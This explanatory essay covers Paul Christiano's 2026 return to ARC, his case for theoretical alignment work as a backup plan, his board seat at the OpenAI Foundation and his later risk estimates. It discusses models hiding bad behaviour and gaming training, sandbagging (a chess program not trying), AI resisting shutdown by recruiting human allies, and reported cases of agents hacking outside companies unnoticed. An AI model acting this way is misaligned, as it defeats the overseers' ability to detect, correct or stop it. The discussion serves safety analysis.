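In his 2026 post *returning to arc*, Christiano announced that he would spend the next six months mainly on ARC's research. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano kept some work advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at CAISI.

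His argument starts from how companies train models to get rewards. Developers penalise bad behaviour when they notice it, but a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by hiding bad behaviour better, and both earn the same reward. A sufficiently powerful model might get the most reward by preventing people from noticing the problem or regaining control. A model with a long-term goal of its own could be more dangerous still, because it would behave perfectly in every test to be widely used, and training would then reinforce that goal.

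He sorted most current alignment research into three kinds, and gave a way in which each could stop working:

| Research | Aim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping generalisation | Adjust training so that models learn the intended behaviour | Very capable models learn to game their training, whatever the details |
| Preventing malicious behaviour | Monitor and restrict models so that a takeover would not succeed | People can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out |
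| Detecting misalignment | Find the problem through tests and interpretability | Developers find it but have no good way to fix it |

Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, the world would need time to develop other methods. He expected a delay of months or years, and thought a four-year delay was less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would be busy with emergencies during the delay. AI systems would help with research, but their conceptual work might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term. He therefore wanted some people to work on a backup plan in advance.

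ARC's plan is his preferred backup, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network computes has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of full success at about 10%. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

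He estimated that a few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If success would halve the risk, a 10% chance of success would reduce it by 5%, assuming nobody else would have solved the problem in time. His figure of about 2% allows for some chance that somebody would. The estimate is too rough for the difference between 2% and 5% to matter much, but it shows that he was arguing for work that would probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded.

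### What he thought in 2016

Christiano supported this case with *Prosaic AI alignment*, a post he wrote in 2016, before he started full-time at OpenAI. "Prosaic" AI is AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano wrote that nobody would know how to align such a system, and that building it might not teach people anything that made the problem easier. Morgan S (2026) quoted the post's opening in a piece of the same title, which marked its tenth anniversary on 19 November.

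Christiano made nearly the same argument in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July. He would not rely on learning how to fix alignment methods by watching them fail, because a model that attacks Hugging Face to get a reward and one that attacks a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability. He had believed for ten years that researchers should prepare before they see the failure. This favours the planned-return explanation, since his reason for doing such work in advance did not come from anything he learned at OpenAI.

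He conceded that the old post concentrated too much on developing new methods and too little on building scientific understanding. This was partly a choice about what the post should cover, but he admitted that he had also underrated scientific understanding in 2016. He returned to ARC while recommending that most other researchers do something else. This mostly shows that he thinks too few people are making this particular bet, and is weak evidence about whether he thinks theory is better than experiments in general.

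### Replies to the critics

One commenter did not see how existing methods could "scale" to superhuman AI when, by Christiano's own account, they had not aligned the models of 2026. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He thinks that existing systems will not take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder.

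He added, without being pressed, that this was one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle and that an AI takeover would happen anyway, because companies applied them badly. In that case, better theory is less urgent than more careful engineering.

The commenter was not satisfied and argued that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely connected with good behaviour. As far as he could tell, recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. He also pointed out that supervision was so poor that models had hacked outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed. The exchange ended with Christiano replying that he counted such training as an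 existing technique and gave it a better chance of helping. If the commenter is right about the incidents, the 20–30% estimate is too low, and ARC's backup plan matters more than Christiano claimed.

Another reader thought the probabilities contradicted each other. Christiano had put his overall probability of an AI takeover at about the same 20–30%, but he also thought bad implementation could cause a takeover even if the methods were sound. The numbers can be consistent. If, to use invented figures, methods break down in 25% of cases and AI takes over in 40% of those, that makes 10 percentage points. If bad implementation leads to a takeover in 20% of the other cases, that adds 15 points, for a total of 25%. Christiano called the match between the two ranges a bit coincidental, and said people might still avoid a takeover after the methods broke down by finding new methods or agreeing not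 to build uncontrollable systems.

Other commenters asked what ARC's explanations could reveal about a model's intentions, and one asked about a chess program that decides not to play well. Christiano answered that ARC's method would never report that the program isn't trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall. To detect a takeover attempt, someone could ask how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. Christiano acknowledged that this fails if the AI system takes over so thoroughly that no investigation would notice.

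The most basic objection was that alignment is not inside the model. Whether an employee has done what a manager wanted depends on what the manager meant, whether the manager was mistaken and who else was affected. Neither a complete account of the employee's brain nor one of a network's weights would settle this kind of question. Christiano partly addressed the objection in his reply to a related question. ARC currently works on questions with exact definitions, and plans to move on to things people can observe. He called it philosophically tangled to point to something like the diamond itself, which has no good definition, and he had only an incomplete story about how to do it. The objection is strong against any claim that ARC could define what people want, but it has less force against a modest version of the plan, because people agree about takeovers much more than they agree about good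 service.

One commenter also worried that an explanation of how a model does something difficult could help companies build a more efficient model that does the same thing. Habryka had made a similar complaint about RLHF. The worry is reasonable if ARC succeeds, but it doesn't apply to ARC's present work, since ARC can't yet explain a network with 432 weights.

### Frontier models as research assistants

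Christiano wanted to hire an "automation lead" to secure models and compute, build software for ARC's researchers and organise their use of language models.

Frontier models therefore matter to ARC again, mainly as assistants for people doing mathematics. In 2020, Christiano's team needed OpenAI to provide the weights of a large model, the means to train it and dozens of people to judge its outputs. ARC can now buy ordinary access to an assistant from several companies, so Christiano does not have to work for a company that trains models. ARC may need a lot of access, though, and a shortage of money or compute could still slow its theoretical work.

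The enabling explanation applies to this new situation in a way it did not in 2021, because language models that ARC did not train can now do some of a theorist's work. Models could not do such work when Christiano left OpenAI, so this does not help explain why he left.

### The OpenAI Foundation board

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee oversees safety and security practices at both the nonprofit and the company, OpenAI Group PBC. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the committee also has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says Christiano joined the boards of both organisations, which is only loosely true,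 since he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Because of his board seat, Christiano, an adviser at CAISI, recuses himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies. The government had appointed him in 2024 largely to design and run such evaluations, so he gave up the central part of his government work to join the board.

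Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safety measures, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about the dangers. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

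Christiano told TIME in 2023 that he saw value in people who were not seen as partisans of an AI company. A board member will find it harder to claim that independence. He seems to have been aware of this, since he asked the world to judge OpenAI and its competitors by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. ARC may also want access to OpenAI's models for its own research, which would give him a conflict of interest because he helps oversee the company.

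The seat gives him a say over how OpenAI handles risk, but no research team and no compute for ARC's theoretical research. His willingness to take it is evidence against a serious falling-out in 2021, but only weak evidence, because five years had passed and he may have thought the position too important to refuse.

### His warnings in November 2026

Christiano has continued to speak publicly since his appointment. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano warned that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. The public might not be able to tell whether the AI system, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

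In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a new interview published on 16 November, Christiano spoke as a private citizen. He said the risk of an AI takeover within a year now looked more like 10% than 1%. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He also argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. OpenAI is one of those companies, and Christiano sits on its board, so he is free, at least in public, to disagree with how it works.

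By ratio, Christiano's September estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%, so the rise since then may be smaller than it looks. But he said that recent evidence had changed his mind a good deal. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him on two developments: the performance of AI systems on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and METR suggesting that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed over 6 to 12 months. Christiano also said that his most obvious forecasting mistake had been expecting slower progress.

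Faster progress hurts ARC's prospects more than those of most alignment research, because ARC must finish its theory before applying it to the models that matter. His 10% estimate for ARC dates from before these developments. If superintelligence arrived within a year of the interview, ARC might have only a few months between learning that its approach works and needing to use it.
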